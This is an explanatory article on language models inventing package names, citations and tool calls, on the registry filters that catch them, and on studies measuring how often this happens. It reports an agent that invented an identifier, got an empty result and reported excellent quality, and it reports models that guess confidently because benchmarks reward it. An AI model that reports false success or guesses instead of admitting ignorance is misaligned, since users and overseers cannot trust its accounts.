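# Hallucinated references in generative models and the filters that catch them

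## What a hallucinated reference is and where a filter sits

Language models often write *references*, which are names or identifiers for particular things, such as software packages, scientific papers, court cases, web addresses, or functions in a program. Some are *hallucinated references*, meaning that the thing did not exist when the model named it. These tend to look ordinary. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references in scientific papers, conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 nonexistent citations for 2025 alone.

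Unlike the truth of a claim, which can take an expert to judge, a package's existence can be checked by looking up its name in the public package index. Many developers therefore put a *filter* after the model, a program that looks up each reference in a *registry* (a package index, a bibliographic database, or a program's own table of defined functions). If a reference is missing from the registry, the filter discards the output and has the model produce another.

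### How a model writes a name

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and all the tokens so far. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) uses the standard name for models that work this way, *autoregressive*. The probability of a whole output y₁ … yₙ for a prompt x is the product of the steps:

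P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model generates package names by the same process. Suppose a user wants to install Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured data, in Python. The import path is `google.protobuf`, but on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, the package is called `protobuf`. A model may suggest `google-protobuf` instead, an example from *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Suppose that after "pip install" the model gives the token "proto" a probability of 60% and "google" 30% (these numbers are made up). After "google", a hyphen might follow with 50%, then "proto" with 90% and "buf" with 95%. About 13% of answers (0.30 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.95) would then recommend `google-protobuf`, which is not among the 706,618 PyPI names that Liu and colleagues collected. Each token is a sensible continuation of the text before it, but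 the model doesn't check the index at any step.

How often the draw falls on "google" also depends on a setting called temperature. The model first computes a raw score z for each token, and the software turns scores into probabilities. *BEAVER* (2025) gives the usual formula, with τ for the temperature:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

In the example, "proto" is twice as probable as "google" at τ = 1, four times as probable at τ = 0.5, and only about 1.4 times as probable at τ = 2. As τ approaches zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, which is called *greedy decoding*. This would prevent the error here because "proto" has the higher score, but it would produce the wrong opening every time if "google" scored higher.

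### Right, existing but wrong, nonexistent

Every reference points to the right thing, to a real thing that is wrong for the context, or to nothing.

| The output needs | Right | Existing but wrong | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Python package for Protocol Buffers | `protobuf` | `avro`, a real package for a rival format | `google-protobuf` |
| A citation for the transformer, the design behind most language models | "Attention Is All You Need" | "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", a real paper on another design | A plausible title that nobody ever wrote |
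| A Python call that downloads data from an address | `requests.get(url)` | `requests.head(url)`, which fetches only the headers | `requests.fetch(url)`, which the library does not define |

Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for function calls in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*. They gave three code models snippets from GitHub with a function name or its arguments missing, then sorted 6,701 wrong completions by hand. They call the use of a valid function that does not suit the task "intent misuse", and the use of a function or parameter that does not exist "hallucination misuse". The models also left out some calls and added others for no reason. A filter on references cannot catch an omitted call, because there is no name to look up.

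*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) separates hallucinations from ordinary errors by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it depends on. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary is an ordinary error because the algorithm is real. Code that imports the nonexistent module `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination because the import itself has to be replaced. Intent misuse is a borderline case. The paper treats it as an ordinary error if the chosen function could meet the requirement under some interpretation, and as a hallucination if the code relies on behavior the function lacks.

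The field uses the word more loosely than this. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, counts an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or "misgrounded", which includes citing a real case for the wrong proposition. When discussing filters, it is better to keep the word for references that do not exist, because an existence check can catch only those.

Citations complicate matters because each one has several fields. *CiteAudit* (2026) calls a citation hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all the essential fields: title, authors, identifier or address, venue and year. By that standard, a citation that lists the wrong authors for a real paper is hallucinated. *HALLMARK* (2026) sorts citation errors into 14 types, including a real DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication) attached to an invented title. A program that looks up only the DOI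 would accept that citation. Whether a citation counts as real therefore depends on which fields are required to match.

Whether a reference counts as hallucinated also depends on the date used to judge it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, judges each package name as of the moment the model produced it, so a name that somebody registered a month later still counts as hallucinated. This rule is sensible because attackers register invented names on purpose. Web links present the opposite problem, since a page that once existed may have disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, call a link to such a page stale, and reserve "hallucinated" for dead links with no copy from any date in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web.

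The same three outcomes occur wherever models name things. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York lawsuit, lawyers filed case law that ChatGPT had made up. For that lawsuit, *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, records ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law. An image caption can mention a frisbee when the picture has none, or say the wrong person is holding a frisbee that is in the picture. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) may have a tool called `delete_file` but call `wipe_disk`, which it was not given.

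Made-up database columns and identifiers are perhaps the worst kind of hallucinated reference, because the failure can be silent. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent on a manufacturing platform that was asked about defects at a bonding station and made up an identifier for the station. The query was valid but returned zero rows. The agent took that to mean there were no failures and reported excellent quality.

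### The loop

A filter of the basic kind works like this:

1. The model generates a complete output.
2. A program extracts the references from it.
3. The program checks each reference against the registry.
4. If all of them pass, the system accepts the output. Otherwise it discards the output.
5. After a discard, the model samples a new output from the same prompt.
6. After a set number of failures the system gives up and returns an error, or passes the request to a person.

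A filter can check only the references it extracts, and extraction can miss some. Churilov uses text patterns to find install commands and a code parser to find import statements, but still takes only the first package after each "pip install". The lookup needs a third verdict, "unknown", besides "exists" and "absent", because servers time out or refuse automated requests. The filter must have a policy for handling that verdict.

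Resampling only helps if the temperature is above zero, because greedy decoding on the same prompt returns essentially the same text, including the hallucinated name. The loop limits the number of tries because the model keeps failing on some prompts even with resampling. Rao and colleagues saw similar failures in a variant of the loop where the model corrects its own links using a link checker. A small model, gpt-5-nano, kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged, and 48 hallucinated links persisted across as many as 14 rounds.

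The loop is a form of rejection sampling, an old statistical method that draws samples, tests them, and keeps only those that pass. The test can also run on unfinished outputs. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) studies a version that does this and backs up a few tokens after a failure. *Constrained decoding* goes further and removes, at each step, every token that cannot lead to a valid output. Liu and colleagues do this for package names in install commands, so after "google-" the model can only complete a listed name.

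Wherever the check sits, it has to come before anything acts on the output. Agents often have a permission check between the model and its tools, and Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, argues that the existence check must come before that too. The permission check reads a tool's risk level from the tool's record. A nonexistent tool has no record, so the permission check has no risk level to base a refusal on, and a system that runs whatever no rule has blocked will try to run the call. A runtime that refuses all unknown names avoids this problem, but Iyer notes that it already contains an existence check.

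### Form, existence and fitness

*Form* concerns whether the reference is well made, for example whether a package name uses permitted characters or a function call parses. *Existence* concerns whether the registry has an entry for it, and *fitness* concerns whether the thing it names suits the purpose. People often mistake evidence of one for evidence of the next.

A malformed name can be enough to show that a package does not exist. Churilov rejected 231 candidate names before any lookup because they broke the naming rules of PyPI or npm, the JavaScript index. A well-formed reference, however, is weak evidence that its target exists. Dasu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2, a 671-billion-parameter model, for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, an npm package that does not exist. The model gave a tidy answer with an install command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip.

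The confusion arises most easily with structured output, where the developer supplies a schema (a description of the required fields and their types) and the software forces the model to follow it. In its *Structured Outputs* guide, OpenAI promises that responses will adhere to the schema but warns that they can still contain mistakes. It adds that the model will try to fill the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, which can produce hallucinations.

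*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the gap on a standard test of function calling. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found a similar gap when it checked the values inside the fields. All 21 models passed its test of JSON, the usual text format for such data, more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

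The exception is a schema that lists the permitted values of a field. If the list is right, any value that fits the schema refers to something that exists. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 listed values in a schema, which is plenty for an agent's tools but far too few for the packages on PyPI.

A reference that exists may still be wrong for the task. Iyer illustrates this with an agent that picks the wrong tool and gives it arguments meant for another. If those arguments happen to satisfy the wrong tool's signature (its declared list of arguments and types), the call is identical to a legitimate one. No check against the registry can reject it, because the only error is in the intention behind the call, which the registry does not record.

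Legal citations have the same problem, and catching it requires reading the source. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes an answer that cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) for a 30-day deadline. The rule is real and on topic, but the answer is too broad because the deadline is longer when the federal government is a party. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". According to *Hallucination-Free?*, that claim can be true only in the narrowest sense, that the links go to real documents.

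Fitness is also harder to measure. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) try to measure it with a score they call package utility. They derive each prompt from a known package and build a reference set from that package and the real packages with the most similar descriptions. The score combines the share of the model's suggestions that fall in the set with the share of the set that the model suggested. A model that suggests nothing gets a utility of zero, whereas a hallucination rate would miss this failure because the model has no hallucinations. The score is still a proxy, as they acknowledge, because packages with similar descriptions are not necessarily interchangeable.

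### Two ways to state a rate

A hallucination rate can be the share of references that are hallucinated or the share of outputs that contain at least one, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose each reference has a 5% chance of citing a work that doesn't exist, independently of the others. An output with 20 references then has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of containing no hallucinated references, so the rate is 5% per reference but about 64% per output. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent averaged 113 links per answer in the tests by Rao and colleagues. Under the same assumptions, about 0.3% of answers with that many links would contain no hallucinated ones.

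*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarizes an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. The audit verified about 97.1 million references in some 2.5 million papers, so it found roughly one fabricated reference per 24,000 and one affected paper per 890.

Real errors are not independent, and the per-output rate can even be lower than the per-reference rate. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, 6.27% of the packages that CodeLlama recommended did not exist, but only 2.7% of its responses contained one, because the 63 invented names were concentrated in about 27 of 1,000 responses. For DeepSeek-Coder, the per-response rate was higher, at 11.6% compared with 8.39% of packages. Refusals also distort the comparison, because an empty answer counts as a clean output and adds no references. Of the five models that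 Churilov tested, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mention (5.02%) and the lowest per output (2.15%), mainly because it declined or returned no usable code on almost a third of the prompts.

Djire and colleagues report two versions of the per-reference rate. The first divides the number of invented packages by the total number of packages across all responses. The second computes a rate for each prompt and averages those rates, so a response whose only package is invented counts as much as a response whose ten packages are all invented.

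The per-output figure matters most for a filter that discards whole outputs. If the existence check is perfect, the share of clean outputs equals the filter's *acceptance rate*, the probability that a single sample passes. At 36%, the system discards nearly two thirds of the outputs after using compute to generate them.

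## Why models name things that do not exist

Even when no real name fits a request, many invented names can be plausible. Suppose a user asks for a Python package that does some niche job, and none exists. The model might assign a 20% probability to answering that there is no such package and split the other 80% evenly among forty invented names (these numbers are made up). The true answer is ten times as probable as any single invented name, but four out of five answers will still contain an invented one.

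Greedy decoding can make this worse. If all forty bad answers begin with "You can use", the model gives those opening words a probability of 80%, and greedy decoding picks them every time. In the training text, a name nearly always follows "You can use" or "pip install", so with each token the model becomes less likely to avoid naming a package. It could still correct itself a sentence later, but the training text contains few examples of this because tutorial writers rarely recommend a package and then add that it does not exist.

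The names look right because the model builds them from parts it has seen many times. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model offered a paper that does not exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. Niimi traced two of the surnames to one real study, the start of the title to another and the journal to a third. The parts fit together, but the model did not check the whole record against a bibliography as it generated it.

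Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of text, whatever the architecture, and would occur even if every sentence in the training data were true. They reject the idea that writing one token at a time causes the errors, pointing out that people also speak one word at a time.

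### Generating is at least as hard as judging

The argument concerns *base models*, which have only gone through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. It compares producing valid outputs with judging whether an output is valid. A calibrated model that is bad at judging validity must also be bad at producing valid outputs.

Take a finite set of plausible outputs and divide it into valid outputs V and errors E. Assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Now set a test in which half the items come from the training distribution, and are therefore valid, while the other half are errors drawn uniformly at random. The model takes the test by a simple rule: it marks an output as valid if it gives that output a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

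error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items that it marks wrongly. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all outputs above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to those same outputs.

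The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. The first is an error above the threshold. Each such error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The second is a valid output below the threshold. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. At most |V| valid outputs are below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest falls on errors.

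Suppose one title is the right source for a claim and 999 others are plausible but wrong. The model cannot distinguish them, so it gives each a probability of 0.1%. That is slightly below the threshold of 1/999, so the model classifies all thousand titles as errors. It misclassifies only the right title, but that title makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No output is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/999, or about 99.9%, and the model picks a wrong title 99.9% of the time.

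The bound assumes error-free training text. Real text contains falsehoods, which should only raise the error rate. The bound also assumes that possible errors far outnumber valid outputs, which is true of titles and package names but not of yes-or-no questions.

The most important assumption is that δ is small. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the model gives more probability to the training text. If δ were not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down by a common factor would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ. Consistent with this, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning when OpenAI tested it on multiple-choice questions.

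### Facts that appear only once

The misclassification rate is high when there is no pattern to learn. A model can learn the rules of spelling, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues base their bound on the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples that answer a question found nowhere else in the training data. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who showed that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new.

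Suppose ten training sentences each give the source of a claim. One claim appears four times, another appears three times, and three more appear once each. The singleton rate is 3/10, so about 30% of future questions should concern a claim whose source the model has never seen. If the model names a source for those claims as often as the training text does, it has to guess. With a thousand plausible titles to choose from, nearly every guess is wrong, so the overall error rate is also about 30%.

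Ten sentences are far too few for the theorem itself, which has correction terms for small samples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Take a singleton rate of 20%, 999 wrong titles per claim and a δ of zero. A million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, whereas 100 million guarantee about 18%.

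*Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), in April 2026. It keeps the main theorems and adds experiments on grading and a discussion of citations. Its supplement describes a simple model that comes close to the bound. The model memorizes every answer in its training data. On an unseen question, it answers "I don't know" exactly as often as that answer appears in the training distribution, and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the example with 100 million citations, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%. The model can detect unseen questions, so it could avoid every error by answering "I don't know" to all of them. But it would then give that answer more often than the training text does, and would no longer be calibrated.

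Real publications fit the singleton account poorly, according to the discussion of citations. Authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and other people cite them, so relatively few papers should appear only once. Yet invented citations are a prominent kind of hallucination. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a lower bound, but it means something else is causing many of the errors.

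Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself is poorly suited to storing titles, since a neural network does this less reliably than a database filled from the same text. They prove that if even the best classifier in a family of models often misjudges validity, every model in the family will often generate errors. Their example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", its prediction depends only on "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. On an even mix of such sentences about men and women, it is wrong at least half the time.

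Package names are probably more like citations than birthdays, because the name of a popular package appears in many install commands. A model that gets such a name wrong has usually had plenty of chances to learn it.

### How often a paper has to appear

A single mention in training text is not enough for a model to recall a paper reliably. Niimi tested how recall depends on a paper's citation count, used as a stand-in for how often the paper appears in training text. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without access to search, to suggest five papers on each of twenty computer science topics, then checked all 100 by hand on Google Scholar. Only 15 records were completely correct, while 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. The prompt had told the model to leave a field blank if it was unsure.

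Niimi scored the records 2, 1 or 0 and split them at the median of 818 citations. The more-cited half averaged 1.245 and the less-cited half 0.725. This gap is inflated because a paper that does not exist has no citations. If all 17 invented records were counted as having zero citations and so fell in the less-cited half, the real papers there averaged about 1.09, and most of the gap disappears.

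The better evidence comes from the real papers alone, for which Niimi measured how closely the generated record matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count, and rose by about 0.2 with each tenfold increase in citations. Accuracy began to climb at around 90 citations and leveled off near 1,200, beyond which the model reproduced records almost word for word.

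GPT-4.1 needed the fewest citations to learn a paper's title and first author, and many more to learn its venue and numbers such as volume and pages. It never reliably learned publication years, perhaps because many computer science papers have one year as a preprint and another in print. It could merge even highly cited papers into one record if their titles and authors overlapped.

These results come from one model, one research field and 100 records, and citation counts are only a rough guide to what is in the training data. They still support the explanation that the errors come from the model's storage. The choice of record fields to check matters a great deal, since checking titles alone would reject 17 of these records and checking every field would reject 85.

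### Grading that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and to stop stating falsehoods with confidence. This *post-training* reduces hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that some persist partly because of how the field grades its models.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. If benchmarks deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90 points. In general, with a deduction of L points, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L).

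Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software issues and runs tests on the result. A fix that depends on an invented package fails those tests and scores zero, the same score a model gets for declining the task.

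The *Nature* version tested several models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column of this table shows how often a model guessed on the questions it did not answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues report the first two rows directly. The other four are approximate because they are calculated from published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Guessed when not right |
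|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gave almost four times as many wrong answers. The order reversed under a prompt that offered credit only for correct answers. GPT-5-mini then declined just 1.5% of the questions and correctly guessed some that it had declined before. It got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

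Scoring models by accuracy also penalizes fixes for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple fix in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy, the share of right answers, from 49% to 42%. They propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. Under these rubrics, the fix improved the scores of all four larger models at every penalty tested. Without the fix, the models guessed too often even when the prompt stated the penalty. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

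The experiment shows that accuracy rankings favor models that guess, but not that the rankings cause the guessing. Testing that would require training the same model under two grading schemes and comparing the results. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, which fits poorly with the theory. And users seldom state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that behaves well under an open rubric may not do so in ordinary use.

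### Models that abstain or look things up

The main objection to the statistical argument is that it covers only calibrated base models, which few people use. The bound does not apply to a model that abstains whenever it is unsure or looks up every name before writing it.

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a program that answers questions using a fixed database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated by their measure, δ. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when uncertain. To avoid hallucinations about facts that a model has no way to learn, post-training therefore has to undo some of the calibration that pretraining produces.

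They reply that search helps but does not change the incentives. If a search finds nothing conclusive, a benchmark that does not penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing. Search also cannot answer some questions, such as the date of a person's birthday when it is not listed anywhere.

That reply is more convincing for birthdays than for package names. Looking up a name in the package index nearly always shows whether it exists, so the main remaining uncertainty is whether the package suits the task. The bound explains where invented names come from, but it doesn't set a minimum rate of invented names for a system that checks them against the index.

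### What happens inside the model

A model can abstain at the right moments only if something inside it distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Two interpretability papers, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2025) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), found *features* that respond to whether a name is familiar. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a recognizable concept.

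According to Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about a name, but a familiar name suppresses that default. The model can go wrong when it recognizes a name but knows little else about it. When they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a real and famous paper that he did not write.

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) compared real and invented names in Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters. The method runs two matched prompts, subtracts one internal state from the other, and converts the difference into the tokens it most favors. One prompt began "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the", and the other was a similar line about a fictional Ludvig von Vogelkirche. The model completed both confidently, crediting Vogelkirche with the first practical electric motor. But in a late layer, the Tesla side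 of the difference contained tokens such as "alternating" and "electric", while the Vogelkirche side contained only pieces of the name, such as "Vog" and "von". The result held when Tuomi used an invented name with the same number of tokens as the real one.

A model's apparent confidence may not show whether the thing it describes is real. Phi-2 gave a specific height for both Mount Cook, a real mountain in New Zealand, and the fictional Mount Silverhorn. The entropy of its prediction, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, was almost the same for both (2.14 and 2.36). Internally, the model linked the real mountain to words such as "volcano" and "climbers", but the fictional one only to round numbers.

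Tuomi found no single "hallucination flag" in these readings, but the method can miss information that does not translate into tokens. The examples were selected from several hundred, all in one small model, and none involves a package or a citation. They suggest that a model can invent an answer without retrieving anything about the thing it names, but they do not show whether a trained detector could use such signals reliably.

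### Why different models invent the same name

Churilov found 104 package names that all five tested models invented. If each model made up names in its own way, even two would rarely invent the same one. Churilov suggests two causes for the overlap but tests neither.

One cause is shared training text that uses informal names. Programmers install the Python library `scikit-image` with `pip install scikit-image` but import it with `import skimage`. Similarly, they import `Pillow` as `PIL`. Tutorials and forum posts mix the two kinds of name, and developers of different models collect much the same public text. The invented package name `google-protobuf` fits this pattern because it resembles the import path `google.protobuf`.

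*Names Can Hurt* (2026) studied coding models that run on a user's own computer. Over 385 runs, its classifier flagged `pil` 36 times and `skimage` once as suspicious package recommendations. Both names are registered on PyPI, so an existence check would accept them, but neither is the project the user would want.

The second suggested cause is that models extend a naming convention too far. Many npm packages are named `@scope/name`, where the scope usually belongs to an organization. Ember, a JavaScript framework, uses the same form for modules such as `@ember/service`, but ships them only inside its main package. A model that has learned the convention treats the module as a package and writes an install command for it. Four of the 104 names are Ember names.

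Churilov offers a similar explanation for why all five models invented names more often in Python than in JavaScript. Python package names mix underscores, hyphens, dots and single words, and often differ from the names used in code, so there are more ways to combine the parts wrongly.

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had 344 invented names in common out of 1,005, or 34%, compared with an average of 22% across all pairs of models. Churilov cannot tell whether this overlap reflects shared training text or similar naming habits. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 overlapped by only 18%, although they come from the same developer and presumably share much of their training text, so shared text alone seems unlikely to explain the pattern. Searching public training corpora for the shared names would help distinguish the two explanations, because a naming convention can lead a model to produce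 a name that nobody has written.

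## How often it happens and which names recur

The first large study of invented package names was *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), and later studies still reuse its prompts. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half the prompts came from popular questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A language model wrote the other half from the official descriptions of popular packages.

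Package names were hard to extract because import names often differ from package names and only 7% of the outputs contained an install command. Spracklen and colleagues therefore also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages the task needed. They then checked each name against January 2024 lists of all PyPI and npm packages.

The models generated 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% did not exist. The average share of nonexistent names was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate overall (3.59%), and a small version of DeepSeek had the lowest among the open models (13.63%). The rate was higher for JavaScript (21.3%) than for Python (15.8%).

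These numbers depend heavily on the method. An earlier blog post by Lanyado put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at 24.2% and 22.2%, while Spracklen and colleagues got 5.76% and 4.05% for the same two models. Part of the 2024 total may also be a counting error. Modules such as `os` and `json` come with Python and are not on PyPI, so a lookup on PyPI alone counts them as invented. Djire and colleagues tested eight small open models and found that this mistake can inflate the Python rate by up to 9.4 percentage points.

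Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether invented names recur. They took 500 Python prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. The original name reappeared all ten times for 43% of the prompts, never for 39%, and one to nine times for the remaining 18%.

Blocking low-probability tokens raised the hallucination rate slightly, by 1.16% on average. It was meant to lower the rate, on the theory that invented names come from unlucky sampling. For many prompts, though, the model apparently assigns the highest probability to the invented name.

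### Five models in 2026

Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026, collecting one output per prompt from each model, or 199,840 outputs in total. The figures below are from the paper's fourth version (November 2026), which replaced all earlier numbers after a recheck against the live registries. The last column excludes prompts that a model refused.

| Model | Hallucinated, per package mention | Outputs with a hallucinated package | Prompts refused | Answered prompts with a hallucinated package |
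|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini drops from first to third when only answered prompts are counted, because its refusals no longer help it. It still ranks ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, despite a higher rate per mention, because it names fewer packages (about 0.7 per answer, compared with about 1.1 for Sonnet). Even the last column may make GPT-5.4-mini look better than it is if the prompts it refused were the harder ones. Churilov also ran it at minimal reasoning effort to save money, so it may behave differently in normal use.

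Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini would have the highest acceptance rate behind a filter, but almost a third of its accepted outputs would contain no usable code, which matters when choosing a model.

Per mention, the differences between the bottom three models are not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 is significantly better than all the others, including the larger Sonnet. Its lead over Sonnet goes against the 2024 finding that smaller models in a family tend to hallucinate more. Churilov has no explanation for this.

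DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, now invents references at a rate within the range of the commercial models. The gap may not have closed for the small open models that people run on their own computers, since Churilov tested none of them.

The rate for commercial models appears to have barely changed between 2024 and 2026. The best 2026 model is level with the best of 2024, and the worst is just under the 2024 commercial average. The comparison is rough, though, because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got many of theirs by asking the models. Churilov's recheck also lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, and the 2024 figures had no such correction. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may also have trained on them. The recheck and any such training would both make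 the 2026 models look better, so the real improvement could be even smaller.

Churilov ran the models without letting them search for packages. An agent that looks up packages as it works could do much better.

### Which prompts produce more invented names

The difference between Python and JavaScript has reversed since 2024. All five models now invent packages more often in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points per mention. The gap is much larger per output. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a package in 5.11% of its Python outputs and 0.60% of its JavaScript outputs. This is partly because Python answers name more packages. The published rates imply that about 70% of all package mentions were in Python, although the prompts were evenly split.

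The rate also varies a lot with the source of the prompts. This table shows the rate per mention for all five models together. "Recent" means topics and packages that were popular in 2023.

| Prompts | All-time favorites | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow questions | 2.28% | 3.10% |
| Written by a language model | 4.79% | 5.44% |

Churilov suggests that synthetic prompts are less like the training text. Another possible reason is that each synthetic prompt was based on one package's description, so a good answer often requires a specific name. Many Stack Overflow questions need only a well-known library, and their answers are probably in the training data.

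Recent topics were also harder for models in 2024, and Spracklen and colleagues attributed this partly to training cutoffs. That explanation works less well for models released in late 2025 and 2026, which were presumably trained on plenty of text about 2023. Perhaps the recent packages are less popular and so appear less often in the training text.

The rates are useful for comparing models, but neither set of prompts is a sample of what people now ask coding assistants. A company that wants to know how often its filter will reject an output has to measure that on its own traffic.

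### The 104 shared names

The five models Churilov tested invented 2,282 different package names, but all five invented only 104 of these (88 for PyPI and 16 for npm). Spracklen and colleagues likewise found that 81% of invented names each came from only one model.

Counting distinct names understates the overlap, however, because the shared names come up far more often. The 104 shared names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 hallucinated mentions in Churilov's data, or 42%. They average 26 mentions each, compared with fewer than two for the other names. Part of this gap arises because a name needs at least five mentions to appear in all five models' output, but 26 is well above that minimum.

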